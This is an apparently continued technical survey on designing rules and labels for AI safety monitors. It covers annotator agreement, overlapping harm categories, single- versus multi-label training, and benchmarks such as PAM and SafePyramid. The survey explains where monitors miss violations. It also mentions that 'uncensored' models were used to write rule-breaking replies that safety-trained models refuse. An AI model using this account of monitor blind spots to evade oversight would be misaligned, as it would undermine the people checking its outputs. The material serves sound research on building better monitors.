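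The team say they found it hard to identify "mutually orthogonal categories", even after several rounds of discussion with the annotators. In the final labels, economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55. If each category applied to 10% of the pairs, this would mean that about 60% of the pairs with one label also had the other, whereas exclusive categories would have a correlation of about −0.11. Insulting and discriminatory behaviour were also clearly associated, as were privacy violations and cybercrime. Most other categories had low or negative correlations, so the overlap was mainly between a few closely related categories.

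Ji and colleagues also report that finer categories are harder to keep separate. They observed this while labelling and didn't test it by comparing shorter and longer lists, but it's easy to see why it would happen. A drafter who merges economic and white-collar crime removes the overlap but can no longer tell the two apart.

Markov and colleagues say that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement, but their subcategories mostly grade severity within one topic. Some cover permitted content, such as sex education or hate speech quoted for commentary. Annotators probably hesitate less when they have a subcategory for text that is borderline but harmless. Adding a new topic next to an existing one doesn't help in this way, and it creates another boundary for annotators to disagree about.

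The PKU team then trained a moderation model on their labels. It reached 93% accuracy on the binary verdict and 71.3% exact match on the categories. The team attributes its weaker results on some categories partly to annotators' biases and partly to "intrinsic overlaps". Exact match requires the model to get all 19 categories right. If errors were independent, even 98.2% accuracy on each category would give an exact match of only 71%, so the 22-point gap is a poor measure of how much harder it is to name the harm. Both scores also compare a model with the dataset's labels, so they don't directly measure how often people agree.

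BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from a sibling project, relied on human annotators. Ji and colleagues say that the joint human and AI process used for their newer dataset gave more consistent labels. This does not prove that people agreed more about the categories, for at least two reasons. An AI labeller with fixed tendencies will label similar texts similarly, which makes the labels more consistent even if no human would have chosen them. The newer dataset also has 32% less garbled or unclear text than BeaverTails, so it was easier to label.

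### How often harms occur together

Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations* that annotators did not use "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" interchangeably. Much of the difference in how they applied the terms came from features of the definitions and from the annotators' characteristics. Researchers often treat the three terms as interchangeable names for harmful text.

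*Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (2025), by four of the same five authors, returns to these terms with a dataset of 3,481 comments on political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five online workers from a pool of 608 judged each comment. They answered a separate yes-or-no question for each term, so they could say yes to all three.

The terms "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" often applied to the same comment. By the majority verdicts in *"HOT" ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023), at least one term applied to 1,100 comments, two or more applied to 706 of these, and all three applied to 263. A rule of one label per comment would remove 969 of the 2,069 labels, or 47%.

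This rate is probably near the upper end of what a safety policy would face. The three terms have similar meanings (the definitions of both "hateful" and "offensive" contain the word "derogatory"), and the comments were chosen because classifiers had scored them as likely to be harmful. The rate also depends a lot on the sample and the question. In this dataset, 36% of the offensive comments were also hateful. In an older study that Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues describe, annotators had to choose between hate speech, offensive language that isn't hate speech, and neither, and they labelled only about 5% of the offensive content as hate speech.

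Li, Fan and colleagues also had the 2023 version of ChatGPT label the comments. It treated hateful and offensive comments as subsets of toxic ones, whereas human annotators, by majority vote, judged 297 of the 959 hateful or offensive comments (31%) not to be toxic. An AI labeller can therefore be quite consistent and still use a different taxonomy from the people whose judgement it is meant to extend, which is another reason for caution about joint labelling.

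The categories in X-Sensitive look more like a real policy. Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) built this dataset in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* from 8,000 tweets and six categories: conflictual language, profanity, sexually explicit material, drugs, self-harm and spam. They hired 523 coders, and at least three read each tweet and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each category. About half of the tweets received at least one label. Those tweets had 1.4 labels on average and never more than four, so between 13% and 40% of them had at least two.

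Much of this overlap comes from profanity, the most common category, which often appears with sexual or conflictual language. An AI system's policy may allow swearing, which would shrink the overlap. But the dataset probably leaves out some real overlaps, because a category counts only if at least one coder said yes and none said no, so one coder's objection can remove a second label that two others chose.

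These figures give a rough idea of *q*, the share of violating outputs that break two rules at once. If *q* were 13% to 40%, the two overlapping detectors in the earlier example would have recall two to six percentage points higher than detectors trained on exclusive rules. At 64%, the figure for comments on political news, the gain would be about ten points. But people wrote these tweets and comments, often in anger, so an operator would have to count overlaps in its own system's replies to know whether any of these figures apply.

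### The verdict and the finer label

Antypas and colleagues report an alpha of 0.56 for whether a tweet was sensitive at all and a modestly lower 0.49 across all the classes. They had also asked coders to separate hate speech from other conflictual language, defined as any attack not based on a protected characteristic. Agreement on this was so low that the researchers merged the two categories. Defining the second category to exclude hate speech had made the two mutually exclusive, but the split failed because people couldn't agree on where the line was.

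Exclusive labels did no better in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of harmful replies in Bengali. Two annotators labelled 300 replies. Their kappa was 0.586 for safe or unsafe, and only 0.286 when they had to choose among four grades. Grades of harm are about the most naturally exclusive labels there are, since a reply can't be both partly harmful and fully harmful. The paper puts the low figure down to the boundary between those two grades, which it calls subjective. (Ordinary kappa treats a difference of one grade as a complete miss, which makes graded labels look somewhat worse than they are.)

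*SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, found better agreement on the verdict. Its annotators agreed on whether a reply was safe in 1,236 of 1,440 cases (86%, kappa 0.714). They also checked the category of harm for prompts, but each prompt already had one of eleven categories attached, and they only had to say whether it was correct. If they rejected it, the prompt went into "Other". Checking a category is much easier than choosing one from eleven. People also tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so agreement reached this way may only mean that nobody objected.

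Some disagreement remains even when annotators don't have to choose between categories. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark with 13 language settings, annotators saw one text and one named rule and decided whether the text broke that rule. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels, which came from a language model, 88.1% of the time for simple user queries and 72.6% of the time for AI replies. The majority verdict of ten annotators matched the label for 82.7% of the replies. The developers had written the replies to lie close to the policy's boundaries, which made them hard to judge.

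The 72.6% is also the nearest available estimate of *r*, the probability that an annotator notices a violation. It is well above 0.5, the point at which allowing several labels starts to work better than forcing a choice of one. But it is only a rough estimate, because it covers harmless replies as well as violations and depends on the language model's labels being right. The annotators also checked only a single rule, and someone checking fifteen may well miss more.

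Judges agree more about some kinds of harm than others, even when they don't have to name a category. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, compares human verdicts with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.59 for misinformation and conspiracy theories. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares automated judges with each other. Two guard models, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, had a kappa of 0.66, but the other pairs of judge models reached only 0.47 and 0.48, and each judge was more sensitive to certain subcategories of harm. If an operator drops the categories and keeps only the binary verdict, judges will still disagree about particular topics, but the operator will no longer be able to see which ones.

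### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree because they lack context, they have different values, the rule is vague, or the text breaks two rules. Exclusive rules help much more with some of these causes than with others.

Exclusive rules help most when replies truly break more than one rule. Suppose that out of 100 harmful replies, 40 break only rule A, 40 break only rule B, and 20 break both. Two annotators read every reply correctly, but they can give each reply only one label and have no instructions for ties. They will agree on the 80 replies that break one rule and on about half of the 20 that break both, or 90% in all. If the policy adds that A takes precedence over B, they will agree on all 100. The tie-break would also make the labels consistent for training a classifier. Without it, the labels for replies that break both rules split evenly, which leads a softmax to give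 each rule a probability of 0.5.

But a checklist would also give 100% agreement here, because both annotators would tick A and B for the 20 overlapping replies. The log would then include all 60 violations of B, instead of only the 40 left when A takes priority. So exclusive rules do reduce disagreement, but much of the disagreement they remove arises because annotators have to choose a single label.

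*HateModerate* (2023), a test set for hate speech detectors, doesn't force annotators to choose a single category. They check whether an example matches a given guideline from a moderation policy, and a sentence that falls under several guidelines appears several times. The hateful part has 4,796 entries for 4,535 distinct sentences, so at most 6% of the sentences appear more than once. Agreement on these entries was 89.64%, with an alpha of 0.521. The remaining disagreement is about whether a given guideline applies, so ranking the guidelines wouldn't resolve it.

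Annotators may also lack context. If the AI system writes a menacing message with a home address in it, an annotator may need to know whether the user asked for a scene in a novel. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) tested how much assumptions about context affect labels. The five authors relabelled samples of 100 texts from existing datasets of toxic language, and gave each text three labels. One was a strict label based on the words alone, another allowed for situations in which the text would be acceptable, and the third assumed that the speaker belonged to the group the text mentions. The majority label for the same text could differ across the three. The authors had expected to agree more often when the context was spelled out, but this didn't guarantee more agreement.

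Real context also changes people's judgments. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged a higher share of comments toxic when they could see the surrounding conversation. Mutually exclusive rules don't fix missing context and may make the problem worse, because an annotator who has to choose between "threat" and "harassment" needs to know more about the situation than one who can select both.

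**Differing values** also cause disagreement that no rearrangement of the rules would remove. In X-Sensitive, younger and non-binary coders were more likely to flag a tweet as sensitive, and non-binary coders agreed with each other far more than the coders as a whole did (an alpha of 0.82 on whether a tweet was sensitive, against 0.56). In the comments on political news, Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues found that raters' general readiness to use a label predicted whether they applied it more strongly than threats, name-calling or anything else in the comment. That comparison slightly exaggerates the role of readiness, because the measure runs from "never" to "always", and real groups of raters differ much less than that.

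*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes two ways to handle such differences. Descriptive annotation records what each annotator believes and treats disagreement as part of the data. Prescriptive annotation asks everyone to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Someone training a monitor on a company's policy usually wants the prescriptive kind, so detailed guidelines and training can suppress some of the differences in values. Removing overlap between the rules does little to suppress them, because two people who disagree about whether mocking a politician counts as harassment will still disagree if harassment excludes threats.

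Vague wording is the cause of disagreement that drafters can do most about, and making the categories mutually exclusive solves part of the problem. With a clear boundary between harassment and threats, annotators know how to label a message that seems to fit both. But they can still disagree about whether an ambiguous message is a threat.

*HateDay* (2024) shows that exclusive classes can work with enough effort. Its annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, where "offensive" excluded anything hateful and "neutral" meant neither. They had extensive written guidelines and practised on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7, a good level of agreement for this kind of material. But practice would have continued until they reached that level, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the exclusive classes, the guidelines or the repetition made the difference.

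These studies suggest that exclusive rules can improve agreement only to a fairly limited extent. They can determine which rule applies when several fit, and make the boundaries between rules clearer. But in X-Sensitive, alpha was already down to 0.56 before anyone had to name a category, and in BabelSafe people disagreed even about a single rule.

### One rule, several readings

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from law to measure and reduce vagueness within a single rule. The researchers took 56 rules from the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models and asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one.

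For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One of these rules calls for replies that "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it's hard to say what would count as breaking it. These percentages overstate how much the models disagree, because a single dissenter is enough to break the consensus. If each model independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, all five would agree only about half of the time. Even so, a developer who trains a monitor on one judge model's verdicts is also training it on that model's reading of the rules.

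Part of the disagreement comes from how literally each model reads the rules. Courts have long argued about whether to follow the text of a law or its purpose, and He and colleagues turned both approaches, along with ten more specific principles of legal interpretation, into instructions for the judge models. Without instructions, all five models tended to read the rules broadly, though not in every case. The researchers then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told all the models to use the same method. For each of these rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

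Rewriting the rules had a larger measured effect. The researchers gave one judge model 12 different interpretive instructions, treated each version as a separate judge, and had a smaller model revise the rule until the 12 verdicts came closer together. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. The results below come from 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

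| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and related rights | Respect | Not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
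| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If exactly one of the 12 disagreed with the rest in every conversation, the entropy would be 0.413. An entropy of 0.033 corresponds to a single dissenter in only about 8% of conversations.

In three of the five cases, the rewriting turned a duty into a prohibition, which probably explains a good part of the improvement. A soup recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but it's unclear whether it "discourages and opposes" torture, and most ordinary conversations raise the same problem. Each rule for a monitor is therefore better written as a prohibition on something an output can do.

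He and colleagues got these reductions by rewording one rule at a time, without changing how the rules relate to each other. A drafter could therefore make a list of overlapping rules much clearer without removing any overlap. It is less certain how far the result applies to people or to a panel of different models, since all 12 readings came from one model. Rewording can also change what a rule means. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and the researchers kept versions in which most of them saw no substantial change, but "oppose torture" and "do not condone torture" don't require quite the same thing.

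More precise wording doesn't always help a model, either. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) breaks existing definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, such as whether they mention a target, and tests three language models with definitions of varying detail. The choice of definition affected each model's performance differently.

### Agreement without correctness

None of these measures can show that a label is right. Two annotators who misread a rule in the same way agree perfectly, and a clearer rule can make everyone apply the wrong policy consistently. He et al. acknowledge that their method makes judgements more uniform but doesn't guarantee that they match what the rule's author intended. Published labels can also be wrong, and HaloGuard's developers found mislabelled examples in safety benchmarks.

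Annotators can also agree more often because they are asked for less information. Suppose a reply breaks the rules on both threats and privacy, and each annotator independently notices each violation 80% of the time. With a checklist, two annotators will tick exactly the same rules only 46% of the time. If they must instead give a single label, and threats outrank privacy, their labels will match 67% of the time, even though they are no more observant. The single label hides most of the cases in which one of them missed the privacy violation.

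A dataset's final labels may also hide disagreement. In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), five annotators each chose one label for every tweet in a set of about 8,300 Amharic tweets, and all five agreed on only 39% of them. When two labels tied with two votes each, the researchers gave priority to "hate", then to "offensive". This is a sensible way to settle ties, but a tweet with only two votes for "hate" can then have the same label as one that all five annotators called hateful. Anyone who trains a monitor on the final labels alone will not see the difference. Antypas and colleagues avoid this by publishing every annotator's answers alongside the combined labels.

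To test whether exclusive rules produce better labels, researchers would need to give the same replies to two groups of annotators, with one group choosing a single rule and the other working through a checklist. They would then score both groups against verdicts that the policy's writers had settled in advance. Arhin and colleagues made a loosely similar comparison, in which three of them labelled texts in several columns and two used only one. But their columns stood for contexts rather than kinds of harm, and because they had so few texts and annotators, they present their results only as propositions for others to test.

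## Training experiments: one label per example or several

A developer who has collected labels must decide how many to train on for each example. Researchers have studied this choice most closely with images, because for years the standard image dataset had only one label per image, even when several applied.

### How ImageNet got a second label

The most common version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures, each with one label from 1,000 classes. Most of the classes are mutually exclusive for a single object, but a photograph can show an ox, a barn and a fence and be labeled only "ox". *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label usually came from the search query that found the picture, so it often doesn't name the most prominent object.

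Adding the missing labels by hand would be very slow. Five experts once needed more than three months for 2,000 pictures, according to *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021). Yun and colleagues therefore used a stronger classifier, trained on extra data, to relabel the whole training set, then trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the relabeled images. Their labels also recorded where in the picture each class appeared. This matters because developers usually train on random crops, and a crop of the "ox" picture may contain only fence.

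The team tested the two changes separately. The table gives the share of validation pictures that the network classified correctly:

| Labels from the stronger classifier | One class | Several classes |
|---|---|---|
| For the whole picture | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| For each crop | 78.4% | 78.9% |

The original labels also gave 77.5%. Allowing several classes added one point for whole pictures but only half a point for crops, which makes sense because a small crop often shows just one of the objects and so needs only one label.

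Some of that one-point gain may not come from labelling extra objects. The single labels were all-or-nothing, while the multiple labels were probabilities, and training on probabilities can help by itself. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the labelled class to all the others regardless of what the picture shows, reached 78.0% accuracy in the same paper. The relabelling also depended on a good classifier to supply the labels. With a weaker one, accuracy fell to 76.1%, lower than with the original labels.

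On two test sets with several labels per picture, the full method raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.0% on one and from 85.3% to 86.1% on the other. Both tests count the network's top guess as right if it matches any of the picture's labels, so they don't show whether the network can find all the objects.

Five years later, most researchers still use the labels from 2012. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation set with seven trained annotators and help from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures showed more than one class and 3.8% showed none. Earlier relabelling projects had found several classes in 11% to 22% of pictures. The estimates differ largely because some annotators looked harder than others. Volkov's team first asked annotators to mark every object, and they marked socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide. The team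 then limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. A safety checklist needs a similar limit, because an annotator asked to "tick every rule that applies" still won't know whether one passing insult in a long reply counts as harassment.

The new labels raised the measured accuracy of general-purpose multimodal models by 5 to 6 points, but raised it by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet's own labels. Some gain is automatic when a guess can match any of several labels. The second group probably gained less because those models had already learned which object in an image tends to get the label in ImageNet. For the same reason, a monitor trained and tested on safety data with one label per example could look better than it is. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that test sets should have several labels per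 example even if fully labelling the training set remains too difficult.

### How a missing label becomes a wrong answer

Suppose the monitor has a separate yes-or-no output for each rule, and an annotator labels the address reply only as a threat. The privacy output still needs a training target. If the developer skipped the unmarked rules, every remaining label would be a "yes", and the monitor could score perfectly in training by always answering "yes". Developers commonly count every unmarked rule as a "no" instead, which *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) calls the "assume negative" approach.

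For the address reply, that "no" is false. If the monitor correctly gives the privacy rule a probability of 0.95, its loss is −log(0.05), or about 3.0. If it wrongly gives 0.05, the loss is only about 0.05. Training therefore pushes it towards missing the violation. The "no" answers also outnumber the "yes" answers, by 14 to 1 with fifteen rules. *Pushing One Pair of Labels Apart Each Time in Multi-Label Learning* (2023) attributes much of the gap between training on one label per example and training on all of them to this imbalance.

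The damage depends on which label the annotators leave out. If they choose at random between two violated rules, an ideal monitor scores each at 0.5, as calculated earlier. If they always choose the more striking violation, the other rule's score falls to nearly zero. For example, if threats always strike annotators more than addresses do, no reply with a threat will have a privacy label in the training data, and the monitor will learn the rule "reveals an address and makes no threat". Subtraction under a precedence order would produce the same rule, but here nobody decided on the order or wrote it down.

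Counting every unlisted label as absent can still work quite well when few labels are missing. *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (2022) describes a network fine-tuned this way on ImageNet's single labels. The fine-tuning improved its scores on both single-label and multi-label tests, although, according to the paper, such training biases a model towards predicting one label. The pictures in the multi-label test had only 1.22 labels on average, so the training pictures were probably missing less than one label each on average.

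### Harmful text with one label

Categories of harmful text seem to overlap more than that. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets with 15 categories, one of which is "none of the above", to test a theorem about filling in missing labels. Each of the 88,762 training texts has one label, for the category an annotator found most salient. For the validation and test texts, ten annotators ticked every category that applied, and a majority vote decided the labels. The paper reports 24,034 labels on 15,063 such texts, an average of 1.6 each, but its table of dataset sizes adds up to only 10,000.

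Their method estimates the missing training labels, and these estimates are called "pseudo-labels". It first gives texts with similar meanings similar label probabilities. Then, for each category, it marks the highest-scoring texts as "yes" until the category is as common in the training set as in the validation set. Finally, it trains a classifier that also uses a graph of which categories tend to occur together.

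The scores below are mean average precision. For each category, the test ranks all the texts by the classifier's score and measures how close the true cases are to the top. A perfect score is 1. All rows use RoBERTa, a fairly small text model.

| Training | User prompts (Q-A) | User prompts (H-X) | AI replies (R-A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote single label | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.217 |
| The team's classifier without its additions | 0.437 | 0.155 | 0.280 |
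| With pseudo-labels | 0.483 | 0.191 | 0.291 |
| With pseudo-labels and the graph | 0.503 | 0.206 | 0.306 |

The score on the first dataset doubles from the top row to the bottom, but most of that difference is between two training setups that vary in several ways, so the second row is a fairer baseline. Compared with that row, pseudo-labels add 4.6 points on the first set of prompts but only 1.1 on AI replies, which are what an output monitor checks. When the team used GPT-2 instead of RoBERTa, a rival method designed for noisy labels scored slightly higher than theirs on the replies (0.276 versus 0.271).

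Even these gains are uncertain, because Kou and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed. Their method also takes the category frequencies and the graph from the fully labelled validation set, so it uses some multi-label information that ordinary single-label training lacks. No one fully labelled the training texts, so the table can't show how much training on single labels reduced accuracy.

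In a smaller experiment that comes closer to that question, the team revealed between 10% and 50% of the true labels for each text in the first dataset. Their method's precision rose steadily as they revealed more, so more complete labels seem to help, at least for ranking texts within a category.

### Asking a language model for the whole list

Kou's team also fine-tuned language models on the pseudo-labels. On the first set of prompts, Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.112 to 0.363 and GPT-2's from 0.115 to 0.407, but both still scored well below the smaller RoBERTa.

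The way language models produce labels may be part of the reason. As described earlier, Ma and colleagues found that Llama 3 models favour one label at each step and suppress the rest, even labels they write later, and that the first label was more accurate than the second. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the model's answers from its internal state just as it began its first label. For the largest instruction-tuned model on one emotion dataset, the classifier reached an F-measure of 0.86 over all the labels, but 0.44 on those after the first. Apparently the model hasn't chosen a second label when it writes the first.

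The number of labels a model gives depends heavily on the examples it has seen. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of examples with several. Fine-tuning a monitor on one label per reply may therefore teach it to stop after one rule, even if the written policy says to list every rule that applies. This extrapolates from prompting to training, but it would be easy to check.

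Asking about each label separately gave mixed results. Ma's team compared the methods on comments sorted by emotion and on comments sorted by moral concern, such as fairness or loyalty. These are the F-measures for Llama 3 70B and for BERT, a much smaller and older model:

| Method | Emotions | Moral concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama lists the labels | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Llama judges each label separately | 0.43 | 0.51 |
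| Llama, fine-tuned, lists the labels | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Asking Llama about each label separately improved its results on emotions but worsened them on moral concerns. It made Llama much less prone to confident errors on both, but the model's probabilities were on average no closer to the spread of human opinion, and the method needs one run per label. BERT outperformed the fine-tuned Llama, which suggests that having a large model write out a list of labels is a poor way to use it for this task.

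These experiments used only one family of models, now fairly old, and didn't test safety rules. Emotions are also unusually subjective. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) reports good results from prompting language models to give several labels to harmful content, so lists of labels can still be useful despite the tendency to favour one label.

### PAM and one output per rule

A monitor can avoid writing a list if it has a fixed output for each rule. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2026), in *PAM*, built one this way, and they generated its training data from the written policy without human labellers. The process has seven steps:

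1. The developer splits the policy into rules. The team used 17, which cover subjects such as medical advice, vegan diets and Middle Eastern cultural norms.
2. A language model writes about 17 sets of instructions per rule for generating test questions. Some name the rule, and others approach it indirectly, for instance by asking about holiday dishes when the rule concerns allergens.
3. Several language models follow the instructions and write questions that a user might ask.
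4. Another model checks the questions and rewrites the unclear ones, about 2% of them.
5. Models answer each question both in line with the rule and in breach of it. Safety-trained models often refuse to write the bad answers, so "uncensored" models do that part.
6. A model drafts a scoring guide from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance). Three judge models score each answer, and their average becomes the label. If a judge finds that the rule doesn't apply, the answer counts as a 5.
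7. The team evens out the distribution of scores and trains a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, with a separate output for each rule.

The training sets range from about 39,000 examples for medical advice to 212,000 for East Asian cultural norms, half of them in English and half in Arabic. The scoring in step 6 differs from "assume negative" because a judge has considered the rule before deciding that it doesn't apply.

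The rules overlap, and the monitor scores each one independently of the others. Fatehkia and colleagues give several reasons for this. Some rules are clear-cut, like a ban on emojis, and others are matters of degree, like age-appropriate language. Rules can also conflict, as cultural sensitivity and fairness sometimes do, and the team wanted operators to choose their own weights and thresholds. A single score for the whole policy would hide a low score on one rule. If a reply scores 1 on one rule and 5 on the other 16, its average is nearly 4.8. An operator needs the separate scores to find the low one and act on it, because they can't be recovered from the average.

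That is an argument about flexibility. The paper doesn't compare this approach with a monitor trained to give one overall score, so it doesn't show which would catch more violations. It does compare 17 separate models with one model that has 17 outputs. The average error on the five-point scale was 0.40 for the separate models and 0.38 for the single model, so the rules could share a model without losing accuracy, and the operator would only have to run it once.

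The team then chose four of the rules and had three people score each reply under one of them. They compared PAM with the average of all three people, and each annotator with the average of the other two. PAM's average error, with the annotators' in parentheses, was 0.71 (1.06) for content suited to children under 13, 0.43 (0.75) for vegan diets, 0.73 (0.71) for Middle Eastern norms and 0.99 (0.88) for medical advice. PAM seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, although an average of three people is a slightly easier target. Because each reply has human scores for only one rule, the test can't show whether PAM notices two violations at once.

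The source of the labels made a larger difference than the arrangement of the outputs. When the team trained on the scores of one judge, Gemma-2-27B, instead of the average of three, the error on medical advice fell from 0.99 to 0.75. (The same change made things worse for the other three rules.)

### The missing comparison

These experiments are only indirect evidence about mutually exclusive rules. In the ImageNet and harmful-text experiments, the categories overlap, so a single label is incomplete. If a drafter rewrites the rules so that no reply can break more than one, a single label is complete. The experiments are therefore evidence against the common practice of giving one label to examples in overlapping categories, but they don't show that a monitor would learn well-drawn exclusive rules less accurately.

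The experiments also mostly measure how well a model assigns categories, whereas a safety monitor is for telling harmful text from harmless text. If the monitor calls the address reply a threat and misses the privacy violation, mean average precision over categories would fall, but the binary verdict would still be right, so an operator who only wants to block harmful replies loses little. The missing label matters more to an auditor, or to an operator who later switches off the rule on threats. ImageNet is an especially indirect guide to the verdict, because its pictures are all supposed to show one of the classes, while most text that a monitor reads is harmless.

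Recent monitors differ in how they use labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to assign each unsafe example one of 14 harm categories. *PGuard* (2026) also chooses among categories within each task, but learns from labels on separate segments of a text. This is similar to labeling crops of a picture, and it could reduce the conflict between categories when a reply makes a threat in one sentence and gives an address in another. *Shieldstral* (2026) turns each harmful text into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is unsafe and whether it promotes violence. Comparing these monitors' benchmark scores wouldn't show which labeling method works better, because the monitors also differ in their training data and categories.

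No published study appears to train the same monitor on an exclusive version and an overlapping version of one policy. To do so, researchers could start with ten overlapping rules and have several people check every reply against each rule. Applying a precedence order to those labels would then give an exclusive version that forbids the same replies. If both monitors used the same base model and texts, any difference between them would come from the form of the rules. The researchers should train separate yes-or-no outputs on both versions, and also a softmax on the exclusive one, to distinguish the effect of the labels from that of the output layer. They would also need to repeat the training with several random seeds and at least two precedence orders.

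The experiment should also include the annotation test proposed earlier, in which one group of people chooses a single rule for each reply. Otherwise the labels in the exclusive version would benefit from the care people took in completing the full checklist.

The main result should be the share of harmful replies that each monitor catches when both wrongly flag, say, 1% of harmless ones. Researchers should report this separately for replies that break two rules, and again after they switch off one rule. They could also add artificial cases in which they know every violation in advance. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes an image dataset of this kind, where each image contains three to five geometric figures and only one of them is labeled.

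The test set would have to be fairly large. Overlapping detectors gained two to six percentage points of recall in the earlier estimates. Researchers would need about 2,600 harmful replies per monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 80% to 83% if each monitor were tested on a different set, and probably fewer if both were tested on the same one. Kou's team has a test set of 1,000 AI replies in total.

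## Monitoring experiments: rules checked one at a time or all together

A monitor can read a whole written policy once and list every rule a reply breaks, or it can answer a separate question about each rule while a program collects the answers. Separate questions only work when each rule can be checked on its own, so experiments that compare the two methods are also evidence about how to write the rules.

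### Finding every broken rule

The most detailed test of whole-policy checking is SafePyramid, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that supplied the earlier example of exception rules. Language models wrote its 1,000 conversations, which average about 13 turns and cover ten subjects, such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. They also wrote three policies for each conversation, with 61,699 different rules in total. The monitor reads a conversation and one of its policies, and must list every rule the chatbot broke.

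The easiest policies contain independent rules, each of which a monitor can judge without reading the others. About half of these rules concern something the conversation clearly settles. The rest are distractors, which fit the topic but concern things the chatbot never did. The linked policies keep all these rules and add exceptions, along with conditions that make a rule stricter. The hardest policies have the same kinds of rules but rest on an invented legal framework with its own vocabulary, so a monitor can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

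In one conversation, a user wants to store voice recordings from a smart-home device without asking customers for consent each time. The chatbot suggests cloud services, outlines a database and supplies a code snippet, while repeatedly recommending a lawyer. It breaks six of the 17 independent rules. One forbids describing database fields as a way around consent checks, another forbids code for storing recordings without consent, and a third forbids recommending cloud services for the same purpose. These rules overlap, since a snippet that uploads recordings to a named cloud service could break both the code rule and the cloud rule.

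The linked policy changes the answer. The user mentions that a boss is pushing for the project, and this triggers an exception that waives the rule on database fields. The chatbot may now describe the database, but it has to warn that someone must legally verify the boss's authority first. (The chatbot did remark that "authority claims like that need verification". The benchmark still counts the exception as broken, presumably because the warning wasn't specific enough. Plenty of careful readers would disagree.)

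The table shows the size of the policies and how often three models returned exactly the right set of rules:

| | Independent rules | Linked rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules per policy | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Rules broken per conversation | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5, exact match | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exact match | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, exact match | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

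Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first because it has the highest average across the three levels on a more lenient score. Newer models would probably do better than any of these.

The rules at the easiest level can be checked independently, but they are clearly not exclusive, because each conversation breaks 5.5 of them on average. The benchmark is therefore a demanding test of overlapping rules. A monitor that finds five of six broken rules gets no credit under exact match, although it would satisfy an operator who only wanted to block bad conversations. The labels also limit the possible score. Other language models checked them, and human experts agreed with those checks more than 90% of the time on a sample. If one label in a hundred were wrong, about 15% of the independent policies would contain at least one wrong label, and a perfect monitor would score about 85%. Nobody has measured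 how trained people perform on the same task.

### Longer policies or linked rules

GPT-5.5's exact match is almost 19 points lower on the linked policies than on the independent ones. The linked policies are much longer, and exact match falls with length even if nothing else changes, so their exceptions and conditions may not account for the whole drop.

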